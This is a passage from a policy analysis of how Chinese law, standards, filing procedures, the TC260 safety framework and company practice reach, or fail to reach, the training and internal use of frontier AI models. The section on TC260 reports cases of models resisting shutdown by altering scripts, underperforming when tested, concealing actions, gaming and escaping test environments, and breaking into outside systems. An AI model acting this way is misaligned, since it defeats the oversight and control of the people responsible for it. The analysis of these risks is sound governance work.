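The first gap is unclear scope. The California and New York laws require large developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. The federal bill would define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model used only in-house.

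The Interim Measures expressly exempt in-house use, but it is less clear how the ethics rules apply to it. A model that writes code for its own successor is both a working tool and part of a development project, and a company could describe it as either.

The second gap is that rules tend to require assessments at fixed points, while an internal model may change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. To avoid this, the EU's code requires a new assessment after a material change in capability, but the developer decides what is material.

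China's ethics rules have much the same weakness, because scheduled checks are months apart and the project leader decides between checks whether there is any change in risk to report.

Kwon and Casper call their third gap information asymmetry. Regulators can learn about a model on sale from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, but if a model stays in-house, they know only what the company tells them. An authority may need details about a model to show that the law covers it, but can't demand those details until it has shown this, and even an authority with broad powers has to know which company to ask.

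This circular problem is easier to solve in China, because officials already have broad powers to inspect data handling and review data activities that may affect national security. They mainly lack a reason to look at one laboratory rather than another. A register of frontier developers would help, as would employees who felt safe reporting problems. Kwon and Casper consider it essential to protect such employees, since insiders may be the only reliable source of information. China's ethics rules allow anyone to report a violation, but an engineer who saw a worrying test result would have to recognise it as an ethics violation.

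Closing the gaps would have drawbacks. Kwon and Casper accept that a duty to disclose information could expose trade secrets, and that a badly placed threshold could burden ordinary research. A rule based on what a model does inside the company would cover the right cases, but regulators would struggle to verify them. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

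### A proposal for mandatory safety policies

Zhang and colleagues propose requiring Chinese frontier developers to have a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for them, and says in advance what it will do if a model has them. For example, it might promise to restrict access to any model that gave a novice substantial help making a biological weapon.

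The proposal is based on China's emergency response system. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security as an area for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Safety policies would supply part of the first two phases, which have to be in place before anything goes wrong.

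The proposal would use the existing registration of public services. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a provider prepares documents on its training data and its monitoring plans, and its model must then pass a set of assessments. Zhang and colleagues would add a safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risk to the assessments. The policy would have to cover several levels of ability beyond the current model's, so that the provider had plans ready before it needed them.

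This would fix much of the problem with testing, but only for models that developers offer to the public. A laboratory covered by the research exemption doesn't register a service, so it would never have to produce a policy or take the tests. Even for a public model, the tests would come after training. A company's policy could still affect its next training run if it covered internal models and the company followed it. A rule for frontier developers would also have to define them, which again raises the question of a threshold.

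The evidence on company practice is about a year old. In May 2024, three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, were among twenty that promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues, relying on reviews from 2025, report that eight companies had broken the promise, including all three Chinese companies and five foreign ones. The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names eleven developers whose policies cover the security of model weights, and none is Chinese.

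Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Developers can test without publishing, however, and DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. The critics' case doesn't depend on the survey figures, because a company that tests voluntarily can also stop, but the figures shouldn't be taken to show what Chinese companies do in late 2026.

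Foreign experience also suggests that voluntary policies may not last. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put the requirement into binding rules. They accept that even a binding policy would work less well against dangers nobody had thought to test for.

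### Gaps in other countries

One reply to the critics is that China is not alone. Guardrails for growth, which the Commons business committee published in November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. One is insufficient control of training, containment and internal deployment before release. Others include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to stop a deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

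Other British committees have raised related concerns. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether reporting requirements and voluntary commitments were adequate after the Hugging Face incident. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that the law does not target those who create and shape AI systems. Its concerns were mainly discrimination, privacy and remedies for victims, so its report supports the comparison less directly.

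The EU, California and New York have gone further, as the accounts by Kwon and Casper and by Zhang and colleagues make clear:

| Place | Are there special duties for frontier developers? | What would the authorities learn about a model used only in-house? |
|---|---|---|
| China | No | Nothing automatically, unless ethics or data rules require a report |
| Britain | No | What the developer chooses to share |
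| EU | Yes | Notice that a model has passed the computing threshold, a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but usually no detailed report on the model |
| California, since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | A confidential summary of risks from internal use every quarter, and reports of serious incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | The same kinds of report, plus registration of the developer |

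The foreign rules also have weaknesses. Officials in California and New York will receive summaries rather than the test results, and have no independent way to check the summaries. Some of the EU duties in the table come from a voluntary code, although developers that don't sign it must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

Britain has a similar gap despite its long interest in AI safety, so the gap doesn't show that China is unusually careless. That doesn't make the gap harmless. California already requires reports on internal models without licensing every experiment, which weakens the claim that regulating such models is impractical.

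### Whether the state can step in informally

The other reply is that the Chinese state doesn't need a specific rule. Officials can telephone a company, summon its managers or issue a warning, and few Chinese companies would ignore them. The government also has several ways to hear about a project. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law that describes the government as the AI industry's investor, supplier and customer as well as its regulator.

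The best evidence for quick intervention is the response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. In February, MIIT warned through its vulnerability database that the agent could take unauthorised actions, and in March the national computer emergency response team warned that it might delete emails and important data by mistake. An industry alliance then told organisations to monitor their agents and shut them down if they behaved abnormally.

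This shows that officials can act within weeks on a danger that existing AI rules barely mention. But OpenClaw was public and popular, so they easily found out about it, and they restricted how organisations used the agent, not how anyone trained it.

Export policy provides newer evidence. In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on 22 October, days after the government proposed its export controls, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Leading developers evidently register when the state asks them to. The account also said that the controls would not cover foreigners' access through apps, websites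 or programming interfaces, so the state was concerned with the transfer of the technology, not with what a model could do.

The state also has people and experience that a ministry could draw on if it wanted to examine frontier models before release. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute published an assessment of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. Caputo counts the state's experience registering large numbers of algorithms as another strength.

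So far, though, most of the visible regulatory activity has been outside training. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) predicts that China will face a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and says the existing control applies at release. That control could keep such a model from the public, but the developer's own staff might already have been using it for weeks.

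None of these episodes involved officials examining a model during training or stopping its internal use. Officials may have done so privately, since informal intervention often leaves no public record. Reports in 2025 that they screened DeepSeek's investors and restricted its employees' travel suggest that they watch the leading companies closely. Watching a few well-known companies could cover much of the frontier, but it would be less reliable for a little-known laboratory or for an ability that the developer had not discovered.

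## Whether checks before release reach back into training

The Interim Measures apply once a service reaches the public, but a chatbot's behaviour depends largely on training done months earlier. The CAC asks about that training before it accepts a filing. A developer that hopes to launch therefore has reason to consider the launch rules while it is still collecting data. Whether those rules also bind it that early depends on how one reads Article 7.

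### Two readings of Article 7

Article 7 covers pre-training and "optimisation training", which includes fine-tuning. In China Law Translate's English version, which AGORA reproduces, providers of generative AI services must:

- use data and foundation models (general models that other developers build on) from lawful sources
- respect other people's intellectual property
- obtain consent for personal information, or have another legal ground for using it
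- take effective measures to make training data better, and more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse
- comply with the data statutes and with regulators' other requirements

The word "providers" creates the difficulty. Article 22 defines providers as those who use the technology to provide services, and a laboratory that has launched nothing provides no services. Yet a developer has to pre-train its first model before it can offer it to anyone, which means before it becomes a provider.

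On a narrow reading, Article 7 never covers training that was exempt when it took place. No article withdraws the research exemption from earlier work once an organisation launches a service. Article 7 would then apply mainly to companies that already run a service and are training its next version. An advantage of this reading is that developers know which rules apply when they train a model.

On a retrospective reading, Article 7 covers a service's training once the service launches, whenever that training took place. A laboratory would break no rule in the Interim Measures while it kept a model in-house, but it couldn't lawfully offer the public a model it had trained on stolen data.

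The retrospective reading fits the text better. If the narrow one were right, a start-up could pre-train on unlawfully obtained data, launch a chatbot and have no duties under Article 7 until it trained again. It would be odd for Article 7 to mention pre-training but exclude the pre-training of almost every developer's first product. Article 8 also gives providers duties on data labelling "in the course of researching and developing" the technology, and Article 19 requires them to explain their training data to inspectors.

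The breach lies in launching the service, when the rules already apply, so this does not punish a developer for work that was exempt at the time. Similarly, someone who makes jam for their family doesn't need to follow the rules for food businesses, but if they start selling it, they are responsible for what is in it.

Neither the CAC nor any court seems to have publicly chosen between the two readings, and lawyers have mostly written about related questions. In the Chinese version of their 2023 commentary, Duan and colleagues said the final text had relaxed the requirements at every stage from development and training to use. They also warned that companies would need creative legal and technical solutions to meet the remaining requirements, including those on training data. That warning would matter much less to a new developer if its first training run stayed exempt permanently.

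解 and 赵 wrote that a launch can begin before its announced date. They warned that a closed trial or an invitation-only test can already count as serving the public, especially once the testers reach a certain number, though they gave no figure. A product sold to companies may also count if they use it to serve the public, for example in customer service.

Under both readings, Article 7 does not apply to a model that never serves the mainland public. For a model that does, the choice between the readings matters less than it seems to, because the CAC can refuse to accept a filing until the developer has accounted for its training data.

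### What the national standard requires

The details are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation for service providers, but it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities and government institutes.

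The standard defines training data as all data used directly as input for training, and a note adds that this includes pre-training data. A recommended standard can't settle what Article 7 means, but this definition shows that the standard's drafters expected providers to be responsible for data used before launch.

The checks begin before a developer collects any data. The developer must take a random sample from each proposed source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, and must not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the developer must sample again and apply the same limit, then filter all the remaining data before using it for training.

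| What the developer or a reviewer checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
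| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The main requirements include the 5 percent limit for sources and the 90 percent mark for answers. The other pass marks come from an appendix of reference methods. These figures are not demanding for a large company. A dataset can pass a manual check of 4,000 texts with up to 160 containing prohibited material.

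The test for personal information is much stricter. A reviewer draws another 4,000 items from all the training data, and the result is non-compliant if even one item contains personal information used without the person's consent or another legal ground. Developers can rely on the PIPL's rule for information already public, but they may struggle to show that it covers every forum post in the sample.

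Of the launch rules, the record-keeping requirements probably have the most effect on development before release. A developer needs licences for open-source data, contracts and assurances for data it buys, and proof of permission to use anything its users typed. For data it gathered or produced itself, it needs collection records, and a reviewer checks at least 1,000 items for details such as the time and source. A team that scraped the web without keeping logs can't honestly produce them later, so a developer that thinks it might launch a model has to keep records from the first day.

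A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, came out on the same day and covers only training data. It has separate chapters for pre-training and fine-tuning, and divides the pre-training chapter into sections on collecting, preparing and using the data.

GB/T 45654-2025 also covers model security. During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. It must regularly audit the software it builds with and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. To prevent leaks, it must also separate the computers or virtual systems it trains on from those that run the finished model. Reviewers check the training records for evidence of much of this, so these requirements reach further into a laboratory's work than the content tests do.

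The developer does most of this checking itself. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft standard published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reports that companies could hire an outside agency for the tests but almost none had. Several Chinese lawyers said the requirements on tracing data and respecting intellectual property were hard to enforce. A company could train on data that breaks the rules and leave it out of its paperwork. In a note to its 2026 translation of the final standard, CSET also doubted that the stricter requirements could be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

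Regulators can still demand more than the written figures. According to Bit Wise, the technology company NetEase said that provincial CAC offices often wanted higher scores, and it advised developers to aim for a 97 percent refusal rate and prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. NetEase sells compliance services, so it had a reason to make filing sound difficult.

### What officials see at filing

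The duty to file under Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it applies broadly in practice. 解 and 赵 advised in 2023 that a service might fall under it simply because its audience was open and unspecified, or because users could post comments.

A guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, gives a good idea of the documents needed for a filing, which the Interim Measures don't list. The developer describes its training data, how the algorithm works and how it reviews content. It submits a security assessment report, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also sets up two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters and one without, so officials can see what the model produces on its own.

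The provincial CAC office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the national CAC, which reviews both again. If the case passes that review, the developer receives a filing number. If either office objects, the developer has to change the documents or the model and try again.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat filing like licensing, while the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many firms only had to register their security assessments. Part of the confusion comes from there being two procedures. The older algorithm filing is largely a formality, but public generative AI products usually need a second filing, in which officials test the model directly.

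Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They said companies fine-tuned a model repeatedly until the CAC accepted its behaviour. One lawyer said a company couldn't really fail, since it could always adjust the model and apply again, though some might have to keep doing so for a long time. This sounds much more like licensing than registration. However, the interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

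Officials can therefore affect training after the original run by sending a developer back to fine-tune its model. They don't watch the original run, and they depend on the developer's documents to learn most of what happened during it.

### One laboratory and two models

Suppose a company in Hangzhou that offers no public services collects one large dataset in 2027 and trains two language models on it. It wants to launch the first as a chatbot. The second writes code for the company's own engineers, and the company does not plan to release it.

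| Date | The chatbot model | The in-house coding model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027: data collection begins | Data law applies and ethics review may apply, but the Interim Measures do not | The same |
| 1 April to 30 June: training | The same | The same |
| 1 July: employees start using both models | Still exempt from the Interim Measures | Still exempt |
| 1 August: the company files the chatbot | It must document the data and tests and give officials access to the model | Nothing to file |
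| 10 November: the CAC has accepted the filing and the chatbot launches | The duties of a provider begin, including Articles 7 and 19 | Still exempt |

In December, a novelist discovers that the shared dataset contains pirated books. If Article 7 is retrospective, the CAC can treat the chatbot as breaching it, order the company to correct the problem and, in a serious case, suspend the service. If Article 7 is narrow, the novelist has to rely on copyright law. On either reading, the CAC cannot act against the coding model under the Interim Measures, even though it was trained on the same books.

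Officials may learn a lot from the chatbot's filing about the data behind both models, but the filing doesn't mention the coding model, because the company has to describe only the service it wants to launch.

The company could also make a mistake by inviting 5,000 outsiders to try the chatbot in September, because officials might decide that it had begun serving the public before the CAC accepted its filing. Using the chatbot among its own employees in July carries no such risk.

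In March 2028 the company might also use the coding model to write training examples for the next version of the chatbot. The standard counts data that a developer produces itself as self-collected, so the company would need records of how it made those examples. But the coding model's own training data would not count as the chatbot's training data, because it would not serve "directly" as input.

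It would be different if the company fine-tuned the coding model and launched it as a chatbot. The original pre-training would then be part of the public model's training, and the company would need its records from February 2027. A laboratory certain that it would never release the coding model might not have kept them.

### How far filing reaches

Developers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025, so the CAC accepted almost 500 in ten months. Another 955 applications had completed local registration, a simpler process for products that call a model someone else has already filed. Guangzhou doesn't require a security assessment report for these products, so registration there gives officials little new information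 about how the underlying model was trained.

These totals are a poor measure of how many models China trains. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025, from the registers for generative AI services and deep synthesis algorithms, and found that the registers track families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, appear under one entry. Some local governments also pay companies for each filing, up to 5 million yuan in one Shanghai district, so part of the growth may reflect the subsidies.

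The treatment of updates is a serious weakness in filing as a way to supervise training. A developer can file one model and then release a far more capable successor under the same product name. GB/T 45654-2025 requires a repeat safety assessment after an "important" update, but the developer does this in-house. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise described continuing contact after launch, so some developers may have told their local office about new versions informally, but the public record doesn't show this.

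The review also comes late. Qian notes that a developer must finish a model before submitting it, and that the process usually takes two to five months. Employees can use the model throughout that time.

Models that nobody outside the developing organization uses don't enter the filing system. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news outlet 36kr counted 305 large models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. Bit Wise points out that academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. Qian likewise says the registers don't include companies' internal models or non-public research, including military research.

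A university can keep its own records of such work. Peking University has a form for campus model projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), that covers models still in development or testing, including those that only the researchers can use. Project leaders enter the number and make of the chips, the location of any outside servers, the amount of each kind of training data, every foreign source of open data and the expected release date. This is close to what officials would want at filing, and the university can collect it much earlier. But the Interim Measures don't require such a form for an unreleased model, and Peking University's form has no questions about dangerous abilities.

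Services offered only abroad also fall outside the checks. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for approval at home. That route is less dependable for a developer that publishes its weights, because people in China can download them too. Compliance Week reported in summer 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials could learn about a model from such talks long before any filing, but the talks concern who receives the technology, not how its developer trained it.

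Abandoned training runs leave even less trace. If a developer stops a run because the model keeps breaking out of its test environment, it has no product and so nothing to file. It might keep the weights and continue the work a year later under another name. Officials would learn of the stopped run only if the later model were released to the public and the developer chose to mention it, or if another duty required a report.

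A model that completes the whole process may still have abilities that nobody has tested. The security assessment mostly checks whether answers are acceptable. It covers some dangerous requests, such as those that promote terrorism or endanger national security, but a model can refuse all of these and still be able to break into a computer network. Bit Wise notes that the draft standard relied on simple questions and answers and did not require developers to try to trick the model into misbehaving. The final version's tests of refusals and generated content work in much the same way.

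The accounts without added filters could help here, because they let officials test the model more directly. The model would still have the refusals its developer trained into it, so testers would have to find ways around those or obtain an earlier version. Testers would also need specialists in hacking or biology, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to concentrate on content.

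The CAC could add such tests without changing the basic system. The researcher Collin Hogue-Spears argues in Compliance Week that extending the assessment from content to capabilities would require new standards but no new legal theory. For instance, developers might have to disclose their models' advanced cyber abilities and face tighter checks after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools. But the Hangzhou company's coding model would still have no filing for the CAC to attach such a test to.

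## Whether official guidance and company practice fill the gap

The Hangzhou company has no clear legal duty to test its in-house coding model for dangerous abilities. But there is official guidance on developing models safely, and some real Chinese developers have started taking precautions that no rule requires. Supporters of the research exemption could argue that this is enough, because no developer wants to lose control of its own systems, and a committee can update guidance faster than a legislature can change a law.

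### The legal status of the 2026 framework

The main official advice is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 has updated every year since 2024. It sorts AI risks into categories and recommends responses. TC260 released it on 14 September at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology centre helped write it.

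The framework is only guidance, so the CAC can't fine a developer for ignoring it. In a state television interview that appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework a yardstick, not a compulsory law. Wen said companies still have reason to follow it, because regulators can measure them against it and users will trust them more if they do.

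Both reasons are much weaker for a closed laboratory, which has no outside users to win over and seldom deals with regulators. Wen says in the English version of the interview, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that regulators may follow the framework when they manage the risks of AI products, but a model that only its developer's engineers use is hardly a product in that sense.

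The framework is more likely to affect such a model through ethics review, where the rules give no test for controllability. A committee that wanted a test could start from TC260's list of risks and ask the project leader how the team would deal with each, but it could also approve the project without consulting the framework.

### Models that break rules, hide abilities or improve themselves

TC260 describes the dangers of advanced models more directly than any binding rule. It warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, give itself system permissions, acquire outside resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. It also warns that a model may deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

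The framework includes examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others exploited flaws in their test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside. TC260 doesn't name a developer, but the last example closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face.

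A separate entry covers the risk that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to launch a cyberattack on another system. TC260 warns that weak isolation and poor monitoring could allow an agent's faulty reasoning to lead to real operations. It also lists dangers to the training process, including theft of a model's weights and hijacking of a training run through flaws in the computing infrastructure.

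TC260 says in the preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, with models optimising themselves and each improvement helping to produce the next. It asks whether AI could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it, and calls for vigilance. Critics of the exemption have much the same worry about internal deployment.

This language is stronger than some official bodies used a year earlier. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank and TC260 are different bodies, so the contrast doesn't prove that policy has changed. Still, TC260 now has examples of models resisting shutdown and escaping from tests, which make the risk harder to dismiss as distant.

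TC260 draws no conclusion about the research exemption from these examples. It calls promoting AI innovation the first priority and recommends tolerance toward research and development. It also supports regulatory "sandboxes", controlled trials in which developers can make mistakes and correct them.

### The guidelines for developing models

Section 5.1 of the framework gives safety guidelines for the research and development of models and algorithms. The next three sections cover building, running and using applications. TC260 treats developers as a separate group from service providers, with their own responsibilities. Section 5.1 can therefore be meant for a laboratory that the Interim Measures do not cover because it does not serve the public.

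The guidelines take up about two of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, while an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine.

The first version of the framework, from 2024, for example, advised developers to consider ethics at key stages of a project, secure the computers they trained on, test models regularly and write up the results. A developer could follow all of this advice and still decide for itself which dangers to test for and how safe a model had to be.

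Advice like this probably helps most at laboratories that are willing to follow it but inexperienced. A university group building its first agent might not know that a model can interfere with its own shutdown script. Once it knows, it can put the script out of the model's reach with little effort. A company that already understands the problem, but thinks a month of extra testing would let a competitor get ahead, has less to learn from the guidelines and more reason to skip the time-consuming parts.

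Wen's interview and SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describe how the framework has grown:

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Risks within AI systems and risks from using them |
| 2.0 (2025) | Wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics; principles for trustworthy AI; rewritten safety guidelines for each stage of development and use |
| 3.0 (2026) | Separate categories for the risks of agents and of "embodied" AI, such as robots; more attention to open-source and supply-chain safety |

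According to SESEC, version 2.0 already covered the whole life cycle, so official advice reached the development stage before September 2026. State media have presented broad coverage, from data and algorithms to the supply chain, as an advance in version 3.0, but the larger change in that version is its attention to agents, which can do damage during a test in ways that a chatbot can't.

TC260's approach to grading risks suits public products better than closed research. TC260 proposes grading risks by factors including where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is, then matching precautions to the grade. A powerful in-house coding model would rank high for intelligence but low for scale, since it might have only a few hundred users, so its developer could conclude that moderate precautions were enough. But if the model can break into networks, the possible damage depends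 little on how many people use it.

### From advice to standards and inspections

Guidance can become stricter over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework as non-binding but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* noted that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

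The next step would normally be a national standard, but TC260 has been slow to revise its plans for these. In January 2025, it published a blueprint of the standards it planned to write to implement the first framework. Version 2.0 of the framework followed in September, but TC260 had not updated the blueprint by spring 2026, according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China.

That March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, were mostly about applications. They included agent safety, safety guardrails, personal information protection and services that imitate human personality. Work on agents could produce useful rules for test environments, but the list had no separate item for dangerous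 capabilities in models that a developer uses only in-house.

Even a good standard on training might have little effect on a closed laboratory. Developers follow GB/T 45654-2025 largely because they want the CAC to accept their filings, and a laboratory with nothing to file would not have that incentive. The government could create another incentive without a new statute, for instance by making compliance a condition of research grants or public contracts.

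Officials have also discussed checks on companies. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described a system of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators, with testing throughout the process. Applying this system to training would address much of the critics' case. However, a guidance document can't authorize officials to enter a laboratory, so a spot check there would need a basis in some other law.

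In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still needed to develop routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. These are relatively familiar security problems, so routine tests for a model that hides its abilities are probably further away.

### Joint promises by companies

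In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. Their promises included having "red teams" attack their models before release to find weaknesses.

This promise covers a period in which the Interim Measures don't apply, so it adds to what the law requires. But it only requires testing before release, so a company could keep its word by testing a model thoroughly the week before launch, after its own staff had been using it for three months. If the company never meant to launch the model, the promise wouldn't require any testing. The promise also doesn't commit the company to any particular response if the results are bad.

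The alliance has since turned to agents. AI Safety in China reports that 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, shortly before OpenClaw alarmed officials. The timing suggests that the industry can sometimes notice a problem before regulators do. The alliance has also collected good practices from cloud providers and tested the security of their services.

Neither set of commitments is law, and earlier promises give some reason to doubt that companies will keep them. The three Chinese companies that made the Seoul promise had still not kept it in 2025. Outsiders can easily notice a missing document, but it would be much harder for them to tell that a company had skipped a private red-team exercise, or had run one and ignored the findings.

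### The delay of GLM-5.3

The clearest recent example of restraint comes from one of those three companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai in English). In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

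Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real flaws, it came behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

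Z.ai had a reasonable case for building such a model, because companies that defend networks need models that understand attacks. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Hugging Face also used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after American models' guardrails stopped them from helping.

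Z.ai had decided to develop the skill, trained the model in it and measured the result before it announced any delay. This matters for the dispute about training because the company's public caution, though real, came at release, the stage that the Interim Measures cover.

Two weeks is also a short time to prepare for a release that cannot be undone. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The pause probably did more to give defenders a head start than to make the published model safe.

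The delay may also have served Z.ai commercially. Saying publicly that a model is almost too good at hacking advertises its capability, and a two-week wait loses few sales. The decision could still have been sincere, but it is a weak test of whether Z.ai would accept a long delay, or cancel a model, if safety required it.

In late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the developer of Kimi, a competing Chinese family of models, was curbing its use for cyber offence. So Z.ai and at least one other developer had responded to the same danger within about three months, without a new law.

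### ByteDance's safety department

A new department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could affect training more directly. On 13 October 2026 the Chinese newspaper The Paper reported, citing an internal email, that the company's AI research unit, Seed, was creating a department for alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and preparedness (planning for dangerous abilities before they appear). The Paper called it the first separate department of this kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

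According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the department will work on the safety of agents and on risks from advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. It will also develop safety assessments, alignment training and risk monitoring. This work goes well beyond the content tests that a chatbot needs for filing.

Seed announced the next day that it wanted to recruit ten researchers. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) adds that the team would get computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. This may be the most important detail, because safety researchers often need a lot of capacity to run long tests with many agents, and a team that has to wait for spare machines will finish its work after the model is already in use.

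Staff in a department like this can see things that no outside body can. They could test a half-trained model, compare versions with and without safeguards, or read the records of an agent that behaved strangely in a test. They could also warn the training team while a problem was still easy to fix, whereas an official receives a filing months later. If the other large Chinese developers set up similar departments, voluntary practice could cover a good part of frontier training.

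How much the department achieves will depend on its authority inside the company. Neither Yicai Global nor AsiaOne mentions a power to stop a training run or keep a model from employees. Without that power, the researchers could report a serious danger and a manager with a launch date could still go ahead. Seed also said it would seek independent testing, which would help if the testers saw models before internal deployment and could publish their findings. In mid-October, the department was only beginning to hire, so it is too early to judge its effect on any model.

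AsiaOne calls the announcement a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. Other companies may have teams doing similar work without publicizing them, or may have nobody doing it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### What outside tests can measure

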